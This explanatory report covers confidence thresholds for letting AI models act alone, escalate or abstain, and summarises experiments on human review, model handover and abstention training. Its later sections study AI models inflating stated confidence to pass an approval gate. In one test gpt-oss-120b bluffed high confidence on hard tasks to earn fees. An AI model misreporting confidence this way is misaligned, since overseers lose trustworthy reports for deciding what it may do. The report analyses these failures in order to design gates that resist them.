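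In a first round, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate of the chance that each was true. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by following it. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on new participants.

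| Who decides | Do people see the AI's estimate? | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | n/a | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about was better than having people approve everything. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases helped very little, and the small gain could be due to chance.

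People went wrong on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, although this did little damage to their own judgement. An earlier study found nearly the opposite bias in professional radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI, so the cause may depend on who the reviewers are.

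The best policy in this experiment maximises accuracy without counting the cost of people's time. Even where the AI was undecided, people improved accuracy by only 12 percentage points. At the shop's costs of 4 units for a mistake and 1 for a review, that improvement is worth 0.48 units, less than the review costs. Reviewers like these would be worth using only if a mistake cost more than eight times as much as a review. Shop staff who can look up a customer's record should do better than strangers judging trivia, but the shop needs to measure how much better.

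In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, assuming people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. Working alone with web access, Sol was right 86.4% of the time. The most accurate policy still sent 13.9% of statements to people, but this raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, or about one extra right answer for every 35 reviews. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

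### Handing over to a stronger model

Handing a case to a stronger model is usually cheaper and faster than handing it to a person, and the same threshold formula applies. Most systems choose between models before the work starts or after the first model has finished. Shaikh instead studies letting a small model stop partway through an answer and hand over to a stronger one. As the small model writes, an estimator updates the probability that the finished answer will be right, using signals such as how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

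If the only alternative is to finish the answer alone, the small model should hand over when this probability falls below

stronger model's accuracy − (handover cost / error cost) + (cost of finishing / error cost).

The last term favours handing over early, before the small model uses more computing time on an answer that will probably fail. But waiting can also help, because the next few words may show whether the answer is going well. In Shaikh's simulation, the formula above, which ignores the value of waiting, handed over 62% of questions at the first token. The best policy handed over early only if the probability of success fell to between 2% and 8%, and applied the full threshold of 75% at the end. It got 96.0% of questions right and handed over 40% of them, while the simple formula got 93.4% right and handed over 68%.

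Shaikh also proves a limit on the harm that a wrong probability can do. At the threshold where acting and handing over cost the same,

extra cost per case ≤ error cost × average distance between estimated and true probability.

As with the wedding venue, a wrong estimate does harm only when it and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. The threshold then lies between them, so the true probability is no further from the threshold than from the estimate. If the shop's corrected confidence is off by 5 percentage points on average, the extra cost is at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 units per request.

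The bound fails if the threshold is wrong, and Shaikh withdrew an earlier claim that it would still hold. In Shaikh's counterexample, a mistake causes a loss of 1 unit and the threshold is 50% when it should be 75%. An estimate of 51% for a case whose true probability is 49% then adds 0.26 units of loss, 13 times the bound.

The distance in this bound also differs from expected calibration error. Model A, which always states 80%, has a calibration error of zero. But if B's confidence figures are the true probabilities, A's figure is 15 points too low on forty requests and 10 points too high on sixty, an average distance of 12 points. The bound is then 0.48 units per request, and the actual extra cost is 0.12.

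Shaikh tried a simple version of the method on 257 short Python problems, with a coding model of 1.5 billion parameters handing over to one of 7 billion. The small model solved 62.3% alone and the large one 80.9%. Handing over partway through an answer reached 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens than letting the small model finish each answer first. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the large model's tokens cost more to produce, so it doesn't show how much money the method saves. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't supply.

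The test also shows that a stronger model's overall accuracy overstates how much it will help on the cases handed to it. The large model failed 43 of the 97 problems that the small model failed, but only six of the 160 that the small model solved.

Suppose the shop's two models fail together at these rates, the stronger one costs 0.1 units per request, and staff are always right. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

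| First model's chance of being right | It decides | Stronger model decides | Staff decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | **0.20** | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 83% | 0.68 | **0.53** | 1.00 |
| 65% | 1.40 | **0.82** | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.06 | **1.00** |

The first model should act alone when its confidence is above about 89%. Requests between 54% and 89% should go to the stronger second model, and the rest should go to staff. A cheap second model raises the threshold for acting alone because escalating no longer costs a full unit.

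Consulting a second model can also be useless. Liu and Du's sales assistant asked another model before passing an uncertain decision to the salesperson. The second model settled only 1.5% of the decisions about whether to commit to a quote. In a smaller test, it agreed with the first model on all 53 decisions the first had been confident enough to make alone. Letting it decide everything raised the median time per decision from under 3 seconds to 47. Liu and Du suggest using it only to write replies and briefings.

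### Gathering more evidence

More evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. Suppose the model thinks there is a 65% chance that a customer deserves a refund. Paying it immediately has an expected cost of 1.40 units, and a staff review costs 1. The shop could instead ask for a photo of the receipt, which causes delay and annoyance that count as 0.2 units. Suppose two-thirds of such customers send a photo that raises the chance to 95%, and the chance drops to 5% for the rest. The model can then pay the first group and refuse the second. It will be right 95% of the time, and the expected total, including the photo request, is 0.40 units.

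Asking for a serial number might raise the chance to 70% for two-thirds of customers and lower it to 55% for the rest. The model would have a little more information, but the request would go to staff either way, so the question would waste 0.2 units.

The shop can't tell from a single confidence figure whether asking the user would help. An agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the user left out something important, and only the second is a reason to ask. Matsnev had agents report confidence in the next action and uncertainty about the request separately. Ordinary code made the agent ask for clarification when uncertainty about the request was high enough.

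Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them with important details removed. The tests were scored by F1, which falls when an agent asks unnecessary questions or fails to ask necessary ones. On the household tasks, the separate figures raised F1 by an average of 73% over a method with one confidence figure, and by 36% over a method that also let the agent see its earlier confidence. This is a good reason to ask for two figures, but the result doesn't include how much a question bothers the user, which the shop would need to know to set its own threshold.

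### Letting the model choose

Some systems let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions: whether guests kept their hotel bookings, whether lenders approved loans, whether readers found Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. They used a fifth set, of ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a side test. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

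DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju included a hint in the prompt to separate the models' caution from their beliefs about their own ability. For example, the hint could be that a simple rule based on credit scores predicts loan approvals with 91% accuracy. They then found the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half its cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
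| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most of its cases even if it were always right. Of the eight thresholds, only the larger Qwen model's is close to the shop's 75%, and neither model size nor model family predicts the thresholds.

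DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint. They compared each model's escalation rate with its earlier behaviour to infer what accuracy it seemed to assume. The assumed accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Mixtral behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, although the models' actual average accuracies were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's assumed accuracy was close to its actual accuracy on average, at 80% against 78%, but on particular groups of cases it ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The assumed accuracies are inferred from behaviour, and a model might escalate for reasons unrelated to its chance of being right.

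Mixtral was the most overconfident of the eight models but also one of the most reluctant to act, which shows why a principal has to measure both.

Telling a model how heavily mistakes were penalized helped most when the model could also reason at length. The next table shows how often two models chose the option with the lower penalty when a mistake was penalized four times as heavily as escalating.

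| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. With the original wording, the trained model always chose the option with the lower expected cost, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

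Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At the shop's cost ratio of four, where small differences in accuracy matter, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it how to use a probability, but not how likely it was to be right.

The shop could supply the missing figure by telling the model that, in the checked cases, it was right about 83% of the time when it stated 95% confidence. But once the shop has that figure, a line of ordinary code can compare it with 75%, so the model doesn't need any training.

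### When nobody takes the case

Abstaining takes no staff time, but it usually does some harm. A refund request that nobody decides is in effect refused, so abstaining would turn away honest customers. Abstaining makes more sense for a chatbot that answers questions about kettles, because a customer who hears "I don't know" can read the manual. If that reply does the shop 0.4 units of harm and a wrong answer does 4, the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

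Developers can express such a threshold as a scoring rule. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*λ*. A model that is right with probability *p* then scores on average

*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*)

if it answers. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold *t*, the developer sets *λ*/(1 + *λ*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

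*λ* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, which matches the shop's refund costs, and 9 for 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that ordinary tests reward guessing, because a guess may earn a point and an abstention never does. An earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proposes that the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which appears to be a mistake, since a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.

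Models don't reliably follow instructions to abstain when their confidence is below a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The added line made the models abstain more often, but they still didn't use the threshold. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than 1 point, when it should have raised it.

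Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, and they still barely took the threshold into account. Larger models may do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted when Gemma 27B would abstain, but without instructions the model kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. Moon reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

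In Moon's tests, using code to compare a recalibrated confidence figure with the threshold worked better at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and used it on another, this method did worse at 75% than offering the "I abstain" option. Code applies the threshold exactly, but the confidence figure still needs a correction fitted on cases like those where it will be used.

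### Training models to abstain

Several teams have used the scoring rule as a reward in training. The model tries each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that this work had trouble with open-ended tasks, where the model didn't explore enough different replies during training.

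A fixed reward builds one threshold into the model, so a company whose costs change has to retrain it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to follow whatever threshold the user puts in the prompt. The paper traces the failure of an earlier attempt to a common training step that divides the scores for each question by their standard deviation.

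Suppose the model attempts a question eight times, giving four wrong answers and abstaining four times. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention 0, the average is −0.5, so each abstention is 0.5 above average and each wrong answer 0.5 below. With a penalty of 9, the differences are 4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the differences into +1 and −1 in both cases, so the training signal is the same whether the threshold is 50% (penalty 1) or 90% (penalty 9). He et al. removed the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so the team gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, which leaves the best choice on each question unchanged.

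A model with 4 billion parameters learned to abstain more often when asked for higher accuracy. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. This improves on models that ignore the requested accuracy, but it is still short of 90%.

The shortfall was largest on questions that the model mostly couldn't answer. On a test of obscure facts, a version with 30 billion parameters got only 8% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, its accuracy still fell an average of 37 points short of the targets tested. A principal can't assume that a model trained this way will recognise a subject it knows little about.

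He and colleagues also compared their method with one that trains a model to state its confidence, then uses code to compare that confidence with the threshold. On a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the threshold, the stated-confidence method scored higher with the small model (0.235 against 0.214), and their method, with its built-in threshold, scored higher with the large one (0.261 against 0.236). The model trained to state its confidence used only multiples of 10%, so the code couldn't distinguish a threshold of 72% from one of 78%.

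For the shop, training a model to say "I don't know" is most useful in a chatbot that can abstain without much harm. For refunds, a stated confidence figure has an advantage over a built-in threshold because staff can compare it with outcomes and correct it without retraining the model. That advantage depends on how the developer rewards the figure, since a model that is rewarded for passing the confidence check may learn to overstate its confidence.

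## When the model gains by sounding confident

A gate lets a model act alone only when its stated confidence is high enough, so the model's autonomy depends on the same figure that estimates how likely its answer is to be right. If a developer's training rewards are larger when the model acts alone, training pushes stated confidence up whether or not the answers get better. The model doesn't have to plan this, because training makes whatever earned more reward more common.

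### A score for honest probabilities

A developer who wants accurate confidence figures can reward them with a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the reporter states its true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true probability is *p* and the model reports *r*, the average Brier score is

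*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The reported confidence *r* affects only the second part, which is zero when *r* equals *p*. For a refund decision that is 70% likely to be right, reporting 70% gives an average score of 0.21, and reporting 95% gives 0.27.

Now suppose the model also earns a reward, w_A, whenever it gets approval to act alone. Let w_C be the weight on the Brier score and *q*(*r*) the chance that a report of *r* wins approval. Leaving out the part the model can't affect, its average payoff is

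w_A *q*(*r*) − w_C(*r* − *p*)².

The simplest case is a reward that rises in a straight line with the report, as it would if the shop approved each request with a probability equal to the stated confidence. Then *q*(*r*) = *r*, and the payoff is highest where its slope, w_A − 2w_C(*r* − *p*), is zero:

*r* = *p* + w_A/(2w_C).

If w_A is 0.09 and w_C is 1, the model does best by overstating its confidence by 4.5 percentage points in every case, up to the ceiling of 100%. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, point out that publishing this constant would restore calibration for everyone who uses the figures. But a straight-line rule makes a poor gate, because it sends some requests at 95% to staff and lets the model decide roughly half of those at 50%. They also prove that no straight-line rule can approve exactly the cases above break-even.

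### What a sharp threshold does

With a sharp threshold *t*, a report below *t* earns nothing extra and a report of *t* earns w_A. A model whose true probability is below *t* can raise its report to exactly *t*, at a cost of w_C(*t* − *p*)². That pays when

*p* > *t* − √(w_A/w_C).

The model therefore inflates its confidence in cases just below the threshold and reports the rest truthfully. Because of the square root, even a small reward for approval matters. The largest Brier score on one case is 1, for stating 100% and being wrong. A ratio of 0.01 in the table means approval is worth a hundredth of that penalty.

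| w_A/w_C | Inflation under a straight-line rule | Lowest true probability that passes a 75% gate | Gate that would keep out cases below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.1 points | 70% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 65% | 85% |
| 0.0625 | 3.1 points | 50% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 4.5 points | 45% | None |

At a ratio of 0.09, the shop's gate lets through requests that the model has only a 45% chance of getting right. Each such request costs 2.2 units on average, while a review would cost 1 unit.

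The last column shows the remedy Lovén and colleagues derive, which is to raise the threshold by √(w_A/w_C). At a ratio of 0.01, the shop would require a stated confidence of 85%. The model then gains by claiming 85% only if its true probability is at least 75%, so the gate sorts the requests as if every report were truthful. Lovén and Tarkoma extend this to all proper scoring rules, although the amount to add depends on the rule. The right threshold doesn't depend on how many hard requests arrive.

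Raising the threshold stops working if w_A/w_C exceeds the square of the difference between 1 and the break-even probability, because even a report of 100% is then worth faking. The limit is 0.25², or 0.0625, for ordinary refunds. For large refunds, with a break-even probability of 97.5%, it is 0.000625, so raising the threshold works only if approval is worth less than 1/1,600 of the worst Brier penalty. The shop also has to know the ratio, and the ratio has to be the same for every request. If larger refunds bring the model larger rewards, there may be no single threshold that works.

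The raised threshold also removes information that a sliding scale needs. At a ratio of 0.01, the model reports 85% for every request with a true probability between 75% and 85%. The Kelly stake would be 0.04 for a request at 76% and 0.36 for one at 84%, but the shop can no longer tell them apart. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the chance of approval can rise along a curve between 75% and 85% instead of jumping at a threshold, provided the curve is steep enough, but the reports still bunch at 85%.

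### The credibility trilemma

Lovén and colleagues build a broader claim on this conflict. They prove that if the most useful action is sometimes less likely to succeed than the gate requires, no model can be as helpful as possible (always picking the most useful action), perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous (having the gate approve everything it does) all at once.

The proof is that a helpful, calibrated model picks the risky action on such a task and reports its true chance of success, so the gate blocks the action. The model can keep any two of the properties by giving up the third. It can report truthfully and hand the case over, exaggerate and act, or choose a safer action that it can honestly be confident about, such as offering a small voucher instead of deciding the refund.

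Stated like this, the result is nearly true by definition, and it depends on a strict meaning of calibration. Lovén and colleagues require the report to equal the true probability in every case. Under the usual meaning, a model that says 80% only has to be right 80% of the time it says so, and the trilemma disappears. Model A, for example, is calibrated in the usual sense, and because it always states 80%, it passes the 75% gate every time. A model can therefore pass an ordinary calibration check after its figures have stopped being informative. The stricter meaning suits a gate because it doesn't allow safe and doubtful requests to get the same figure.

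The more important part of their argument is the model's incentive to sound confident, along with their proof that the principal's best gate creates that incentive. Choosing a gentler rule doesn't solve the problem, because rules gentle enough to leave the reports easy to correct sort the cases badly.

Checking outcomes reveals inflation only slowly. Lovén and colleagues show that, unless the reports are close to 0 or 100%, the number of observations needed to detect an inflation of Δ is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the inflation roughly quadruples the number needed. By their formula, about 600 checked cases are enough to detect an inflation of 10 points with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it. About 2,400 are enough for 5 points, and fewer are often enough in both cases.

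### A test by selection

Lovén and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, in 540 configurations that varied the reward for approval, the threshold and the amount of selection. They used best-of-*N* selection rather than gradient training, so the model's weights did not change. The model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 100 problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and a program kept the answer with the highest payoff, calculated from its Brier score and a bonus for passing the gate.

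Without the bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. Adding a bonus with four times the weight of the Brier score made the score 41% worse than selecting without a bonus. Stated confidence also clustered where the theory predicts. On problems where the model's success rate was below a 70% threshold, 66% of the selected answers had confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% of answers taken without selection. Two other small open models showed the same pattern.

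The program picked answers that earned the bonus because its formula included the bonus. The experiment shows that optimising this payoff damages calibration, but not that a model learns to exaggerate. The confidence figures also came from token probabilities. When Lovén and colleagues used stated confidence instead, the model stated 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% of the others, so there was almost no variation to select on.

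Their theory is less definite about training. Near a sharp threshold, a slight exaggeration lowers the model's score and earns nothing unless it reaches the threshold. Training in small steps could therefore leave the model stating its honest confidence. The model would learn to exaggerate only if it sometimes exaggerated a lot by chance and was rewarded for it.

### The Confidence Game

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent restrained only by its reputation, with no scoring rule. A user has a series of tasks, each worth 1 if it succeeds. She can do a task herself at a cost of 0.50, which always works, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent has an 85% chance of success on tasks that are easy for it and a 15% chance on hard ones. It knows which kind each task is and reports one of the two figures. At these prices, the user does better by delegating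 if the chance of success is above 60%.

The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents always report the truth, and others report whatever earns the most fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how capable it is, and she sees the result only if she delegates.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, because an agent free to choose its reports would do better by misreporting. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would take a failure after a report of 85% as bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. An agent could then claim 85% on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

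Once the user considers that the agent might lie, a failure can damage the agent's reputation, but that may not deter it from bluffing. Suppose the user would stop trusting the agent after one failure, and bluffing on a hard task earns a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent then gains by bluffing on every hard task if it values the current fee at more than 85% of the next. If it is more patient, it bluffs on some of them. An agent with a reputation strong enough to survive a failure bluffs on all of them. Arghal and colleagues prove these results for two rounds, where the second represents the entire future.

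They then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place and asked for 4,000 reports. The model claimed the high figure on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, according to the prompt, and on 98% of the easy ones. Since the prompt gave the true probability each time, the false reports can't come from poor self-knowledge. Where the theory predicts a bluff every time, the model bluffed 72% of the time, mostly because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate.

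The prompt also told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, that such an agent's reports need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its fees. The result shows that a model will misreport its confidence when that serves the goal in its instructions, but it is weak evidence about a model with no such instructions. The share of bluffs also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% across the five versions with usable rates. The main result comes from the version with the lowest share.

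### What the exaggeration costs

Arghal and colleagues measured the harm as a share of the gains from delegation, meaning how much more the user gets with an honest agent than by doing every task herself. A user who took the agent's measured reports at face value lost 68% of those gains. Of that loss, 71% came from information the reports no longer carried, so about 48% of the total gains would be lost to any user. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could recover the rest of the loss, about 20% of the total gains.

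Knowing that an agent bluffs may not help the user. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and every agent reports its confidence as gpt-oss-120b did. In 100 tasks, the agent reports high confidence on 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. Its chance of success when it reports high confidence is just under 60%, so a user who understands the agent should do everything herself. She avoids being fooled but loses the help of an agent that could have done half her work.

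More capable agents reduce the harm but don't remove it. If all the agents are strategic, a user who believes their reports is better off without the reports unless at least 64% of the agents are the more capable type. Even if all of the agents are that type, she loses 36% of the gains she would get from honest agents.

### When a correction stops working

Recalibration or a shrinkage factor can correct a model's overconfidence if every figure is too high by about the same amount. These corrections may not work if the model is rewarded for passing the gate, because the reward can lead it to give good and bad cases the same figure, and its figures may change again when the shop corrects them.

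Suppose the shop starts with model B, which accurately states 95% on forty requests and 70% on the other sixty. The developer then retrains the model with a reward of 0.09 for each approval, with the Brier score given a weight of 1. Raising a report from 70% to the 75% approval threshold adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty, so the model now states 75% on the sixty doubtful requests. The shop checks a fresh sample, finds that requests marked 75% are correct only 70% of the time, and stops approving anything below 95%. After another round of training, the model can get the doubtful requests approved only by stating 95%, which adds 0.0625 to the expected penalty, still less than the 0.09 reward for approval.

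The model now reports 95% confidence on all hundred requests and is right on 80 of them. The gate has turned model B into model D. The shop can correct the 95% to 80%, and it should then let the model decide everything, at a cost of 80 units. The gate cost 68 units with the original model B. No correction can recover the 12-unit difference, because the reports no longer show which forty requests were safe.

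Arghal and colleagues found signs of both problems when they used real questions. They asked gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions, once plainly and once inside the game, without telling it how likely it was to be right.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Right answers | 73% | 67% |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
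| Right answers among reports of 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

A shop that had fitted its correction to plain questions would read a report of 90% or more as 87%, open the gate and allow a Kelly stake of 0.47. Inside the game, the model is right on only 74% of those answers, just below break-even, so the right stake is zero. Exaggeration explains only part of the gap. The model also answered fewer questions correctly inside the game, and Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why. The old correction fails whatever the cause, so the shop should fit a new one with the gate in place and the final prompt in use.

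### Charging for approval

Researchers studied forecasters with a stake in the decision before the recent work on AI agents. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying her a proper score minus whatever she gains from the mayor's decision. She then gains nothing by changing that decision, so she does best by reporting her forecast truthfully.

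The developer of an AI model would subtract w_A from the model's reward every time the gate approves a case. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their setting, every scheme that makes truthful reports optimal amounts to a proper score with this deduction. If the shop needs only a yes or no, it can sort the cases equally well by raising the threshold instead. The deduction is better for a sliding scale because it keeps the reports distinct.

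The developer has to know how much approval is worth to the model, and a small mistake matters more than one would expect. If approval is worth 0.09 and the charge is 0.08, an incentive of 0.01 remains. The charge removes almost nine-tenths of the reward, but the range of cases where the model gains by inflating its confidence shrinks only from 30 points below the threshold to 10. Boutilier offers some reassurance, since the remaining misreports lie close to the threshold, where the principal loses little by deciding wrongly.

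Hiding the threshold also helps a little, because a forecaster who is unsure where it is gains less on average from exaggerating. Boutilier notes that some incentive remains, however. A model that receives approvals and refusals throughout training could also learn roughly where the threshold is.

### Commitment and separate estimators

Lovén and colleagues suggest that the principal commit in advance to a list of actions the model may take alone, and give everything else to a competent person. Their proposal also needs a mechanism that blocks untrue reports, which they assume exists. Providing one is the hard part, because a principal who could recognise an untrue report wouldn't need the model's confidence. The fixed list is useful even without that mechanism. If a rule bars the model from deciding any refund above a certain amount, however confident it is, the model gains nothing by exaggerating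 its confidence on those refunds.

Their other proposal is to have one part of the system choose the action and a separate estimator supply the confidence figure that the gate uses. The developer trains the estimator only for accuracy. Because the estimator gets no reward when an action is approved, it scores best by reporting its true estimate.

The estimator needs as much knowledge of the case as the model that acts, which may not be possible. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests also had nothing to gain from approving fixes, yet they could barely tell working fixes from broken ones. Alves and Vermeersch's trained estimator did much better by using the model's internal activity, which a company that rents its model usually can't access. Small errors also matter, because the share of cases on the wrong side of the threshold grows in direct proportion to the estimator's error,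 according to calculations by Lovén and colleagues.

The separation also has to last. If the shop later compares several estimators and keeps the one that automates the most requests, it undoes the separation by rewarding the estimator for approvals.

### Approving at random

Randomised approval was designed for a different problem, that the principal sees only the result of the option it chooses. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper scoring then fails to produce truthful forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast about an untried option. If the shop scored only the requests its model decided, the model could avoid a bad score by reporting low confidence. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that simply picking the option with the best forecast doesn't always reward honesty, whichever scoring rule the principal uses.

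Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 how to restore honest forecasts in that setting, as Lovén and colleagues recount. The principal gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides each score by the chance of choosing that option. Suppose the shop approves 90% of requests above its threshold and 10% of those below. It can score only one in ten of the lower group, so it multiplies each of those scores by ten. On average, every report then counts as if the shop had scored it in full. *Securities Based Decision Markets* notes that forecasters needn't know the exact rule, as long as they trust that every option could be chosen.

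This doesn't cancel a reward the model gets from approval itself. Lovén and colleagues make this point about their own setting, where the reward comes with the task and the principal can't adjust it. Raising a report above the threshold still improves the model's chance of approval by 80 percentage points. With a reward ratio of 0.09, the range worth inflating shrinks only from 30 points to 27.

With random approval, the shop also knowingly lets some doubtful decisions through. For an ordinary refund with a 50% chance of being right, approving one in ten at random adds 0.1 units to the average cost. For a large refund it adds 1.9 units, and for an action that can't be undone it would be reckless. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random decisions by asking experts to forecast something observable that stands in for the unseen result.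 The shop has an easy stand-in, because staff decide every escalated request and can record whether they agree with the model.

### Whether deployed models have this incentive

Neither research group shows a deployed model that has learned to exaggerate its confidence to pass a gate. Lovén and colleagues note that the usual methods of training on human preferences contain no proper scoring rule. They say these methods produce overconfidence because raters prefer answers that sound sure. The conflict between accuracy and approval begins when a developer adds a reward for accurate confidence to training that also rewards acting alone. Lovén and colleagues think the field is moving that way.

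A shop that buys a finished model and applies the gate in ordinary code is fairly safe, because the gate's decisions never reach the model's training and so can't teach it to inflate its confidence figures. The incentive to inflate them can return if the supplier trains later versions on the shop's records and counts each escalation as a failure. It can also return if the supplier's fee depends on how many requests the model settles alone, because the supplier then has a reason to prefer versions that sound confident, even if nobody there intends to mislead the shop.

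The shop can create the same pressure itself. If it tries ten prompts and keeps the one that sends the fewest requests to staff, it is doing by hand what Lovén and colleagues' program did with 32 answers. It should instead choose the prompt with the lowest total cost on checked cases, counting both mistakes and reviews.

Telling the model about the threshold, or asking it to settle as many requests as possible, may lead it to report higher confidence if it follows instructions well. The shop can measure the effect as Arghal and colleagues did, by asking for confidence on the same requests with and without those lines in the prompt. This takes no staff time, and if the figures are higher with the lines, the shop can leave them out. The comparison won't reveal exaggeration that the model learned in training, since that would appear in both sets of answers.

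## Limits across many tasks and revision over time

The shop uses one estimate of the success rate for every request where the model states 95% confidence, so an error in that estimate affects all of them, even if nothing encourages the model to exaggerate. If the estimate is 83% and the true rate is 76%, the estimate is 7 points too high. The shop will also need to update it over time, because requests change and suppliers replace their models.

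Suppose the model decides 100 unrelated requests. If the shop knew the success rate was exactly 83%, the number of right decisions would typically fall within about 4 of 83. There would be less than a 2% chance of fewer than 75 right decisions, the point below which reviewing everything would have been cheaper. But the shop's estimate comes from only 40 checked cases and a prior equivalent to ten more. Including that uncertainty raises the typical variation to about 6 and the chance of fewer than 75 right decisions to about 10%.

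### Staking on many tasks at once

Hsieh and Barmish describe a small-stakes formula for placing several bets together. It uses the average gain on each bet, the average squared gain, and the average product of the gains on each pair of bets. For *N* tasks of the same kind, it reduces to

stake per task = *m* / (*s* + (*N* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the average gain per unit staked, *s* is the average squared gain and *r* is the average product for two different tasks.

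No published work appears to apply this formula to tasks that share a calibration estimate, so the next step is a new calculation. If the shop knew the true success rate, the results of two tasks would be independent and *r* would be close to zero for a small edge. When the rate is uncertain, *r* is larger, because a rate below the estimate makes both tasks more likely to fail. Suppose the estimate is a Beta distribution worth *n* cases, including the prior. The variance of the success rate is then 1/(*n* + 1) of the variance of a single result, so *r* is about *s*/(*n* + 1). Substituting this gives

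stake per task = single-task stake × (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N*),

or roughly *n*/(*n* + *N*) of the single-task stake.

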